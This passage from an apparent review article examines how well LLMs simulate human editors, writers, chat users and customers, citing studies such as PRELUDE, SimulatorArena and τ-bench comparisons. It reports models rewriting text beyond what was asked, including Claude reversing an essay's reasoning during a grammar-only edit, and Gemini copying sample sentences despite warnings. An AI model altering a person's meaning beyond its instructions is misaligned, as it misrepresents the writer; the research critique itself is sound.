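Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built an alternative, PLUME, in which the user and the assistant each write their own version and the assistant learns from the differences. This removes the draft's influence, but it also makes edit distance nearly useless, because separately written texts differ in wording for many reasons, most of them unrelated to preferences. In another of their examples, an LLM wrote two haikus about hot dogs from identical instructions. The edit distance between the haikus was 17, while the distance between one of them and a plain sentence was 16.

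Better guesses about a user's preference should mean less editing, so a strong negative correlation between the quality of the assistant's guess and the edit distance is desirable. For summaries, the correlation was −0.54 when the simulated user edited the assistant's draft, but only −0.17 when the user wrote independently. PLUME therefore relies mainly on an LLM judge, which rates how clearly a text shows each part of the preference.

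PLUME's users also have unusual preferences. One wants emails to be "blatantly sarcastic", and another wants encyclopedia summaries to rhyme and to read like a screenplay. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose preferences far from an LLM's normal style so that an assistant that had learned nothing would score badly. This is sensible for comparing learning methods, but few people have preferences this strong or apply them this consistently. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues leave a full-scale trial with people to future work.

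Anchoring is a problem when a simulation is meant to find out what a person really prefers, because it biases the evidence. If the aim is instead to predict what people will do with an assistant's draft, anchoring is part of the behavior, and a simulated editor that ignores the draft would be wrong.

### GPT-4o and people on the same task

Gröner and Chiou used a simplified version of PRELUDE to test whether simulated and human editors would lead to the same conclusions. They shortened 20 Wikipedia articles to between 136 and 293 words each. GPT-4o summarized each article, then played the user, deciding whether the summary suited a given audience and revising it if not. The audience was young children watching an educational TV show, a high-school class, busy managers or young adults on social media, and stayed the same for all 20 articles.

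The study compared three versions of the summarizing system. The baseline did not learn from the user's edits. The second version had up to five earlier pairs of original and edited summaries in its prompt and had to infer the pattern of edits from them. The third kept a list of the user's preferences and updated it after every edit. With three runs for each combination of audience and system, the simulation produced 4 × 3 × 3 × 20 = 720 pairs of summaries.

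The score was the BERTScore between each summary and its edited version, so a summary the user did not edit scored 1. Both learning methods beat the baseline after one example but did not improve further. For managers, the running list brought no clear gain, because GPT-4o's ordinary summaries were already close to what GPT-4o judged suitable for them.

In the second experiment, people edited summaries of ten of the articles for either children or managers, each using one of the three systems. They saw the article, the summary and a description of the audience, rated how suitable the summary was, then edited it in a text box.

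Neither the people using the system with five examples nor those using the baseline improved significantly between the first summary and the last. Scores rose significantly with the running list, but Gröner and Chiou don't trust this result. Everyone in that group seemed only to cut sentences, with little or no rewording. The system also took longer to load, which may have driven away the more committed participants and left those who were content to do the minimum. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither learning method was worth its extra computation, although the simulation had favored both.

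The simulation was partly right. Like GPT-4o, people found the original summaries more suitable for managers than for children, by about 22 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and they changed the children's summaries more.

### What the two kinds of editor changed

The finished summaries differed most for the children's audience. GPT-4o's averaged 157.3 tokens, compared with 87.6 for people's. They were also easier to read, scoring 76.8 against 63.6 on the Flesch scale, which gives higher scores for shorter words and sentences. The instructions asked for simple words and an exciting tone, so by this measure GPT-4o followed them better than people did. These differences also make GPT-4o a poor imitation of the people in the study.

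GPT-4o's summaries also had a lower type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number: 0.66, compared with 0.75 for people. The ratio normally falls as a text gets longer, because words like "the" recur, and GPT-4o's summaries were longer, so the lower ratio isn't evidence of a poorer vocabulary. Multiplying the ratios by the average lengths gives roughly 104 different words for GPT-4o and 66 for people. A fair comparison would use extracts of equal length.

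People often shortened a summary without rephrasing what was left. One participant, editing for children, removed the release dates and the types of customer from a summary of Google's note-taking tool NotebookLM, leaving two rather clumsy sentences. The system inferred from this edit that the user wanted a factual tone and no figurative language, which doesn't suit exciting children's television. The participant may have just wanted to finish, but a system that treats every change as a preference can't detect that.

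The learning methods also had trouble with length, the main thing people changed. In one case, GPT-4o correctly noted that the user had shortened the summary a lot, but it didn't record the length before or after, and later summaries were no shorter. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that CIPHER most often missed the user's wish for brief texts or short sentences.

Some people did rewrite thoroughly. One began a summary for children with "A while back, there was a silly and fun app called Emojli". Gröner and Chiou say this sort of writing has a natural imperfection that GPT-4o failed to pick up, even though this was the last of the ten summaries and the system had earlier edits to learn from.

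GPT-4o's most obvious fault as an editor was rewriting text that was already suitable. In a run without the yes-or-no step, the system had learned to open with "Hey there, awesome explorers of the digital world!" The simulated user changed this to "Hello, little adventurers of the digital playground!" and reworded the rest just as heavily. Both openings suit young children, so the system could learn nothing about the audience from the edit. Gröner and Chiou suspect that the temperature of 1 was partly responsible.

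With the yes-or-no step, GPT-4o could leave such summaries alone, and the advantage of the learning methods grew. The size of the simulated benefit therefore depended on the design of the simulated user. It may also have depended on using GPT-4o as both the user and the assistant. When GPT-4o writes down that a user likes a playful tone, the same model that made the edit reads the note, so "playful" has the same meaning in both roles. A person may mean something different by it. Using one model as the editor and another as the assistant would show how much this matters.

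### How far to trust the comparison

Of the 76 people recruited, 64 finished. Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 who took less than five minutes, which isn't enough time to read the instructions and ten summaries. They then excluded 16 who left the first summary unchanged, which they took as a sign of a lack of effort. That left 30 people: 9 with the baseline, 13 with the five examples and 8 with the running list.

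The second exclusion is harder to defend than the first. A simulated editor should reproduce people's tendency to leave a passable draft alone, and 16 of the 46 people who had spent long enough on the task did so with the first summary. The exclusion could also make the system appear to improve. Everyone who remained had edited the first summary but could leave later ones unchanged, so the average score might rise even if the system had learned nothing. The baseline group showed no significant rise, so this bias was probably not large.

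Gröner and Chiou repeated the analysis with these 16 people included and again found a significant improvement only for the running list. The published figures for that test are inconsistent, because a *t* of 2.24 with 14 degrees of freedom gives a *p* of about 0.02, not 0.002, but the result is significant either way.

With groups this small, a lack of significant improvement is weak evidence that there was none. Even with 13 people, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. So the human experiment didn't confirm the benefit seen in the simulation, but it couldn't rule out a modest one. The evidence that people and GPT-4o edited differently is stronger, although the 130 human summaries for children came from only 13 people and covered half as many articles as GPT-4o's 180 summaries.

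People and GPT-4o also had slightly different editing tasks. People could consult the source article, whereas GPT-4o's prompt contained only the summary and the description of the audience. This doesn't explain why people's summaries were shorter, because putting back missing facts from the article would have made them longer. Only people had to include an open question when editing for children.

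Effort is a more likely explanation. People were instructed not to take too long over each summary, and they spent an average of 28 minutes on all ten. GPT-4o's prompt included no instruction about time. It described the audience but not the editor, so it gave the model little of a role to play. Gröner and Chiou didn't try a persona prompt describing a paid participant with nine more summaries to get through. Such a prompt might have led to lighter edits, or just to exaggerated laziness.

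They acknowledge most of these limits, including the small sample and the use of a single model from 2024, and say other models might capture style better. They present the study as a cautionary case rather than a general rejection of simulated participants. The simulation also helped them plan, since its scores leveled off early and let them halve the number of articles for the human participants. No one seems to have published a repeat with a 2026 model. Newer models may well be better at leaving a text alone when told to, but heavy editing has continued in models after GPT-4o.

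### Essays revised by their authors and by LLMs

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared people's revisions of their own essays with revisions by GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The essays came from *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022), for which 86 people each wrote a newspaper opinion piece for or against self-driving cars. Most were university students, and the other 14% were mainly postdocs and lecturers. A few days after submitting a draft, each writer received individual feedback from an expert and revised the essay. The average length rose from 516 words to 568.

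Abdulhai and colleagues date the essays to 2021. They may be a few years older, since one describes a fatal accident from March 2018 as recent. In either case, people wrote and revised them before ChatGPT existed. The LLMs received the same first drafts and expert feedback, so each draft has a human revision and several machine revisions.

One measure of the difference was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often two texts use each word. If *P* and *Q* are the word frequencies in the two drafts and *M* is their average, it is

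$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The divergence is zero if both drafts use the same words equally often, and it grows as their word frequencies differ more. When writers revised their own essays, it was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. It averaged 0.476 for Claude, the model that changed the essays' meaning least, and was nearly three times the human level for GPT-5-mini.

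The models also made the essays both more impersonal and more emotional. The table shows how the frequency of different kinds of words changed when the prompt was simply to revise the essay.

| Kind of word | Authors | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | typically under 5% either way | up 57% to 90% |
| Pronouns | typically under 5% either way | down 40% to 60% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | typically under 5% either way | down 25% to 50% |
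| Words with positive associations | typically under 5% either way | up 37% to 54% |
| Words with negative associations | typically under 5% either way | up 24% to 38% |

To compare meaning, Abdulhai and colleagues used a neural network to turn each draft into a list of numbers. They then plotted the drafts along the two directions in which they differed most and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The human writers' arrows are short and point in different directions, while those of all three models are longer and point roughly the same way, toward an area with no human essays.

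The plot suggests that the models revise essays in similar ways, but it may exaggerate how closely they agree. If the two directions were chosen using the models' revisions as well as the human drafts, a shift common to all those revisions would probably dominate the plot, and the human writers' varied changes could be lost in the dimensions left out. A measure of agreement calculated from the full lists of numbers would be more convincing. The vocabulary results don't depend on the plot.

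### When the instruction is to fix only the grammar

Abdulhai and colleagues claim that language models change the meaning of an essay even when asked only to correct its grammar. In one example, the writer argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude's grammar edit kept the conclusion but reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", although no grammatical error required the change.

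On average, however, grammar edits were small unless the model was also given the expert's feedback. By one measure of meaning, GPT-5-mini's grammar edits shifted the essays by 0.042 with the feedback and 0.013 without it. For Gemini, the figures were 0.033 and 0.012. The feedback covered problems such as an unclear order of ideas, so following it required changing more than the grammar. The prompt included an instruction to revise the essay for grammar, but none to leave everything else alone. Much of the shift was therefore a response to conflicting instructions, although the example shows that a model can do real damage to an essay in the process.

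The prompt for "minimal" edits asked the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, but didn't ask for minimal changes. With the feedback, divergence in vocabulary averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 for the three models. Claude changed its words more under this prompt than when told only to revise the essay (0.570 compared with 0.476). By another measure of meaning, Gemini and GPT-5-mini shifted the essays by 0.24 to 0.35 under the "minimal" prompt and by about 0.04 to 0.05 under the grammar prompt. Because the amount of change depends on the instruction, an experiment that asks for a rewrite will overstate how much the models change an essay by default.

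The prompts asked the models to improve the essays, not to revise them as their writers would have. A good professional editor might also change more than a student with about an hour to spend. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that an assistant should still aim for what the person would have written with enough time and effort. By that standard, the writers' own second drafts are a reasonable comparison, though time and effort limited them too. For simulating writers, the study shows what happens when someone treats the output of an ordinary editing prompt as human revision. It doesn't show how well the same models would do with a persona prompt, examples of the writer's earlier revisions or fine-tuning. In ScholaWrite's test on single edits, fine-tuning did teach a model to leave most of a text unchanged.

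### What people keep from an LLM's draft

The best evidence for the anchoring objection comes from people who have edited LLM drafts, because the objection is about people. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people each wrote two texts alone and edited four drafts. Personal style matters for all of these texts, which included wedding vows and apology letters. Participants first listed the details they wanted in each text. For the four drafts, OpenAI's o4-mini turned those details into a text of about 150 words, and participants then had to spend at least two minutes making it sound like themselves. In effect, they had their own style preferences, whereas a researcher wrote the preferences of the simulated users in PRELUDE.

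Baumler and colleagues measured style with a neural network trained to place texts by the same author close together. The table gives the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

| Finding | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Editing moved the text closer to the person's unassisted writing | 0.55 |
| Editing moved the text away from LLM writing | 0.41 |
| The edited text was still closer to LLM writing than to the person's own | 1.43 |
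| Different people's edited texts were more alike than their unassisted texts | 1.42 |

People's edits moved the text more toward their own style than toward other people's. But they left largely the same text in place, and each edited text still resembled other people's edited texts more than it resembled the editor's own unassisted writing.

Some changes were small matters of taste, such as "comfortable" for "cozy" or "help" for "assistance". One person cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others added clichés. People reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, which a program that only adjusts style would not do. Typos and unusual punctuation also made texts more like their editor's own writing. This fits with the natural imperfection that Gröner and Chiou found lacking in GPT-4o. A simulated editor that always writes clean text will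 leave out such imperfections.

Most participants didn't seem to notice how much of the LLM's style remained. They rated their edited texts as no less representative of themselves than the texts they had written alone (*g* = 0.01). Their ratings of the edited texts and drafts correlated with the measured similarity at only 0.244. Baumler and colleagues leave open whether people overlook traces of the LLM or the neural network picks up features that people don't think of as part of their style. In a survey afterward, 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a draft than write alone when style matters, and 3 said they would use the draft as it was.

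In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who let an LLM write much of their essay felt that it was less creative and less in their own voice than people who had no LLM did, though the two groups were about equally satisfied with the result. The heavy users also took a neutral position 69% more often. People with access to the LLM chose how heavily to use it, so some of these differences may reflect who chose to rely on it. Those who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without one. The people who wrote vows and letters may have been more satisfied with the voice of their writing because Baumler and colleagues made everyone plan the content and spend time editing.

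The study of vows and letters doesn't measure anchoring cleanly. Each person's edited and unassisted texts were for different tasks, so someone's apology might be compared with their wedding vows, and two short texts show little of anyone's style. Baumler and colleagues say they may therefore have underestimated how well people matched their own style. The participants also used invented details and had nobody to send the letters to. A closer test would have the same people write some letters from scratch and edit drafts of others on matching subjects, with some drafts written by other people instead of an LLM.

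Even so, the result goes well beyond the hot-dog example, because most of the draft's style survived editing by people who cared about the style. A program that rewrote every draft in a person's unassisted style would simulate that person's editing poorly. The edited letters would also be poor material for teaching a model how the person writes alone.

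## Writing as a particular person

An LLM can imitate a particular writer from a description, from writing samples or through fine-tuning. A persona prompt describes the writer, for example as a cheerful retired teacher who likes short sentences. It requires no texts by that person, but few people could describe their own style precisely enough for someone else to copy it. A prompt can instead include a few samples of the person's writing, and the model has to infer the style from them. Fine-tuning usually takes many more texts.

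### Measuring a likeness in style

Most of the tests come from forensic linguistics, which includes working out who wrote a disputed text. In authorship attribution, a program learns from texts by a fixed group of authors and picks the most likely author of a new one. An imitation succeeds if the program attributes it to the person being imitated. In authorship verification, the program receives two texts and predicts whether the same person wrote both.

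One way to verify authorship is to have a neural network turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its style. The software then calculates the cosine distance between the two lists, *a* and *b*:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The distance is zero when the lists point in the same direction, and it grows as their directions diverge. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) applied this method to Amazon reviews. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. A threshold of 0.265 separated the two kinds of pairs best, so an imitation passed if it was closer than that to the person's real reviews.

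Another method builds a profile of each author from countable features, such as punctuation and types of words. A new text's Mahalanobis distance from the profile is

$$D = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

where *x* lists the features of the text, *μ* lists the author's averages, and Σ records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. With a single feature, *D* is the number of standard deviations from the author's average. Suppose a blogger uses ten exclamation marks per post on average, with a standard deviation of five. A post with 20 is at a distance of 2. If the standard deviation were two, the same post would be at a distance of 5, because this blogger hardly ever strays that far.

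AI-text detectors only estimate whether a machine wrote a text. An imitation could have many of an author's habits and still be flagged because it also has some of an LLM's habits.

### Imitating everyday writers from a few samples

Famous authors are a poor test of imitation from samples, because the model may have been trained on their books. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) used texts by 400 less prominent writers: journalists, employees writing emails, bloggers and members of online forums. GPT-4.1 summarized each of about 40,000 texts. Six LLMs then each turned every summary into a new text in the original author's style, using five of that author's other texts, chosen at random, as samples. Four of the models also wrote from the summaries alone, to show how much the samples contributed.

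The table gives the results for one of the better imitators, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as percentages. Attribution counts as correct if the right author is among the program's five best guesses. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time for the 50 journalists and about 3% for the 150 email writers.

| Genre | Attribution, genuine texts | Attribution, five samples | Attribution, no samples | Verification, genuine texts | Verification, five samples | Verification, no samples |
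|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 95 | 92 | 88 | 89 | 97 | 94 |
| Emails | 80 | 60 | 29 | 89 | 96 | 86 |
| Forums | 90 | 36 | 19 | 88 | 66 | 53 |
| Blogs | 96 | 44 | 20 | 91 | 21 | 10 |

Gemini's apparently near-perfect imitation of journalists depended little on samples of their writing. Journalists tend to cover their own subjects, so a program can often recognize them from the content. Content also affected verification, because each imitation was compared with the text that its summary came from. This probably explains why imitated news and emails could score higher than genuine texts. The gain from adding writing samples is a better measure of imitation. For attribution, the gain was 31 points for emails, 25 for blogs, 16 for forums and only 4 for news, calculated before rounding.

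The models did better when their imitations were compared with style profiles. In a smaller test, averaged over three models, 83% of the imitated blog posts were closer to the right author's profile than to anyone else's, compared with 82% of genuine posts. But the imitations were farther from the profiles than genuine texts were. Both results are possible if a model reproduces some of the differences between bloggers but adds the same traits of its own style to every imitation.

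Results from the AI detector GPTZero support the same conclusion. It classified at least 99% of the genuine texts in every genre as human. With five samples, Gemini's imitations passed 54% of the time for emails and about 20% for the other genres. GPT-4o's passed 17% of the time for emails and less than 1% for the rest, though Wang and colleagues suspect that the detector is especially good at recognizing text from GPT models.

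Increasing the number of samples from two to ten barely changed attribution or verification. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text lowered attribution for emails from 69% to 36%, perhaps because a narrow selection shows less of the writer's range. Choosing samples of about the same length as the new text raised the share of forum posts that got past the detector from 11% to 52%, but lowered the share closest to the right author's profile from 72% to 57%.

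Newer models given only samples of a person's writing still usually fail to pass as that person. Gupta and Ishihara gave six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, three Amazon reviews by one person and asked for a review of a different kind of product, which removed most of the clues from content. They chose the 100 most consistent writers out of 2,144, which should have made the task easier. The six models wrote 2,400 reviews. Gemini 3 Pro passed as the author 32.5% of the time, Claude 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, and the other three never.

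Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With a simple prompt, its 200 reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples, or nearly four per review. One was "I shop on Amazon for everything and think they are great". The writers repeated themselves much less. When the researchers randomly split each person's six reviews into two sets of three and compared the sets, they found only 58 identical sentences among all 100 people. Gemini still copied 690 sentences when a second prompt strongly warned against copying. Claude copied 11 with the simple prompt and 17 with the second. Anyone who uses these measures to assess a simulated writer should check for copied sentences first.

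Other work suggests that simple prompts seldom fool verification software. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reached that conclusion by having GPT-4o rewrite one author's texts in other authors' styles. More elaborate attacks can do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study in which impersonation with open models succeeded up to 78% of the time.

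### Training on an author's books

Fine-tuning changes the result, at least for professional authors. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) imitated 50 prize-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and models received the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

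For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained the copy to turn each description back into the excerpt, which matches its later task of putting given content into the author's words. They left out the passages that the test was based on.

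The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages without knowing which one a person had written. The table gives the odds of choosing the LLM's passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so a number above 1 favors the LLM.

| Readers and question | Prompted LLMs | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
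| Trained writers: better written | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers: better written | 1.82 | 5.42 |

These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are, because the odds of choosing one passage fall as the odds of choosing the other rise. The 8.16 means the trained writers chose the LLM's passage about 74% of the time, since (0.74/0.26) ÷ (0.26/0.74) ≈ 8.1. The reversal is still large, and it also appears in AI detection, where one leading detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned passages shared little wording with the originals, so copying doesn't seem to explain their success.

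The two groups of readers may have been judging different things. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyzed the reasons trained writers and 131 lay judges gave for such choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and organization, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. The trained writers' judgment is therefore better evidence of similarity in style.

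Other people wrote the human passages in imitation of each author, so the experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can beat skilled imitators, but not that it writes as the author would. The fine-tuned result is also based on only 30 LLM passages, one per author, each paired with three human ones.

It is also uncertain whether the method would work for an ordinary person. Success did not depend on how much an author had published, but the reported training costs imply that even the smallest job covered almost a million tokens, whereas five emails contain perhaps two thousand. For everyday writers, the gap remains when the model has only samples, and these experiments did not test fine-tuning on a modest amount of personal writing.

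### Imitating how a researcher thinks

A person's writing also reflects which problems they notice and how they try to solve them. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this from 3,422 papers by 217 AI researchers. They extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from each paper's introduction. Given a researcher's papers on earlier topics, the model has to produce this chain of reasoning for their most recent topic. Because the topic is new, copying old methods or vocabulary should not be enough.

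The table shows GPT-5-nano's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well the results matched the researcher's usual perspective and way of framing a problem.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the researcher's work | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| Another researcher's work | 2.74 | 3.28 |
| The researcher's work on earlier topics | 3.02 | 3.51 |
| The researcher's other work on the new topic | 3.55 | 4.07 |
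| The researcher's actual reasoning | 3.77 | 4.29 |

The models did no better when given a researcher's earlier work than when given nothing, but they did better than when given another researcher's work, which is the fairer comparison if any extra text distracts the model. They seem to have learned something specific to the researcher, though this helped much less than work on the new topic did. They did slightly better at avoiding approaches the researcher had criticized, and the researcher's earlier work raised Qwen's rating for this from 3.62 to 3.83.

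The scale is hard to interpret, since even a model that had the actual reasoning scored well below 5. An introduction is also a poor record of a researcher's thinking. Researchers write it after the work is done, to persuade reviewers, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that discussion and revision shape it. A model that did well on this test would have learned how a researcher justifies a project, which may differ from how the researcher came up with it.

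### Predicting what people write to an assistant

The messages people send to AI assistants are short and often careless, so imitating them takes different skills from imitating a novelist. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested LLMs on this task using WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Given a person's opening message and the chatbot's reply, an LLM had to write the person's next message or indicate that the person would end the conversation. Running each of nine models with each of 46 usable prompts on 2,000 English conversations produced 828,000 simulated messages.

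The researchers compared the LLMs' messages with the real ones on 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style. The correlations were low, especially for grammar, and the choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model. But the correlations were low partly because the task is hard. Twelve people who tried it on a sample of the conversations matched the real users no better than the LLMs did, except in grammar. Nobody can reliably guess a stranger's next message from a single exchange, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a message is unrealistic.

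The LLMs' failure to stop is clearer evidence. They continued the conversation between 87% and 99% of the time and were worse than chance at predicting its end, whereas the people were better than chance. The LLMs matched users best when the users already wrote like LLMs, in long, polite messages with few typos, so such a simulator would represent some users much better than others. Ivey and colleagues compared only the messages, so their study can't show whether using a simulated user would change the evaluation of an assistant.

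### Simulated users who ask for a document

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulated users rate assistants as people do. The researchers collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine LLM assistants, about half on math problems and half on writing a document. For the documents, people chose an email or letter, a blog post or a piece of creative writing, answered questions about what they wanted to say, and worked on the text with the assistant. They then rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

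GPT-4o played the same users, given either basic information about the task or a detailed profile of the person. An LLM wrote each profile from the person's real conversation, noting their preferences for the document and habits such as message length, grammar mistakes and how they gave feedback. GPT-4o also rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. With the profile, the correlation between these ratings and the human ones rose from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents and from 0.61 to 0.77 for math. A simulated conversation about a document cost about 10 cents, compared with $6.50 for a real one.

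A simulation could reach a correlation close to 0.55 just by identifying the two weakest assistants. The correlation covers 27 averages, one for each assistant and type of document, and people rated all the assistants about equally for documents except for two small models from the Phi-3 family. If these two came last for every type of document, a simulation that put them last and everything else in random order would have an average rank correlation of about 0.52. The simulation without profiles may have done little more than this, but the one with profiles probably ranked some of the other assistants correctly too.

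The profiles had an advantage, though, because they came from the same conversations whose ratings the simulation was meant to predict. If an assistant kept misunderstanding someone, the profile might describe that person as demanding, which would make the simulated user harder to please. Profiles from earlier conversations would be a stricter test. Dou and colleagues also used their best simulated users to rank 18 assistants, including GPT-5, but most had no human ratings to compare with.

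### Simulated and real customers

Many tests of AI agents, assistants that can take actions, rely on a simulated customer. In τ-bench, a widely used example, the customer has instructions, such as to return part of an order, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. A program then checks whether the records are right. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person completed four of 18 retail tasks. The agent was always GPT-4o.

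The researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer too, and picked three tasks at each level of success: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The simulated average was therefore 50% by design. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages are close, but they hide errors in both directions. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On those with a simulated success rate of 60%, it managed only 39.0%. The researchers summarized such gaps with the expected calibration error:

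$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level *i* and $w_i$ is the share of human attempts at that level. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 points.

Part of this error may come from sorting the tasks by so few runs. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. If some of the "impossible" tasks were like this, repeating them with the same simulated customer would also have produced some successes. The small number of runs can't easily explain the gap in the middle of the range.

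The simulation also represented some groups better than others. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

Success rates did not differ significantly between countries. Among Americans of all ages, they did differ significantly between dialects, at 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who tested only with the simulated customer would have missed the difference between dialects.

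The researchers also compared 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people, who more often misunderstood the task or did only part of it. The choice of simulator also affected the agent's score. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did, a difference that could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

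*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people, 31 simulators and all 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

The likely reason is that simulated customers are too easy to deal with. They tend to give all their details at once and stay polite when the agent makes a mistake, whereas one real customer's complaint began "This is ridiculous". Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. To turn such differences into scores, Zhou and colleagues compared the simulator's rate *M* with the human rate *H*:

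$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48 out of 100. An overall index combines many such scores with how closely simulators match people in success rates and ratings of the agent. On this index, separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The behavioral scores compare only average rates, not how much customers differ from one another.

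The comparison also exposed a problem with the automatic check. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures. A more realistic customer would not fix this, because the program checks only the records and whether the agent gave the required information.

Both studies suggest that simulated customers can mislead developers about how good an agent is. Neither compared simulated customers' ranking of competing agents with a human ranking, so they don't show whether simulated customers would pick the wrong one. The human participants were also following written instructions, and someone trying to recover their own money might behave differently.

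### Persona prompts and caricature

An obvious remedy is to describe the user better, but this can lead the model to write a caricature. For example, a model told to review a phone as a retired farmer might keep mentioning tractors. In 2023, Myra Cheng, Tiziano Piccardi and Diyi Yang proposed a way to measure this in *CoMPosT*. They call a simulation a caricature if it is recognizably different from the model's default answer and exaggerates the traits associated with the persona. They found that GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature when it played members of political or marginalized groups and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. GPT-4o's overexcited summaries for children's television look like a related fault.

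Later tests have found other limits to what descriptions can do. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt for GPT-5-mini based on differences they had found between simulated and real customers. On 50 tasks, the prompt made some of the simulator's habits more human, but the simulator's overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates with it moved further from its success rates with real people. Dou and colleagues found that the more a profile contained, the less faithfully the simulator followed the parts about how the person interacts. Simple corrections can still help, since when Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, the calibration error shrank for some of the groups that the simulation had represented worst.

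### Training on real users' messages

The alternative is to train a model on what users wrote. *Flipping the Dialogue* used about 344,000 WildChat conversations to build UserLM-8b. GPT-4o summarized in general terms what each user wanted, and the model learned to write each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to produce a signal that ends the conversation. Training worked better from a base model than from an instruction-tuned one, perhaps because instruction tuning had already taught the model to behave like an assistant.

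UserLM-8b avoided several faults of assistant models prompted to play the user. Its F1 score for predicting when a conversation would end was 64, while none of the prompted assistants scored above about 15. When the assistant in the conversation asked the simulated user to answer the question that the user had posed, UserLM-8b stayed in the user role 94% of the time. GPT-4o did so 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer.

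GPT-4o's score as an assistant clearly depended on which model simulated the user. On math and programming tasks, it scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. *Flipping the Dialogue* treats the lower score as more realistic, but no people did the same tasks for comparison, so it could be too low. UserLM-8b sometimes left out information the assistant needed. It also added demands that were not in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users do both, but the assistant's score depends on how often the user does them.

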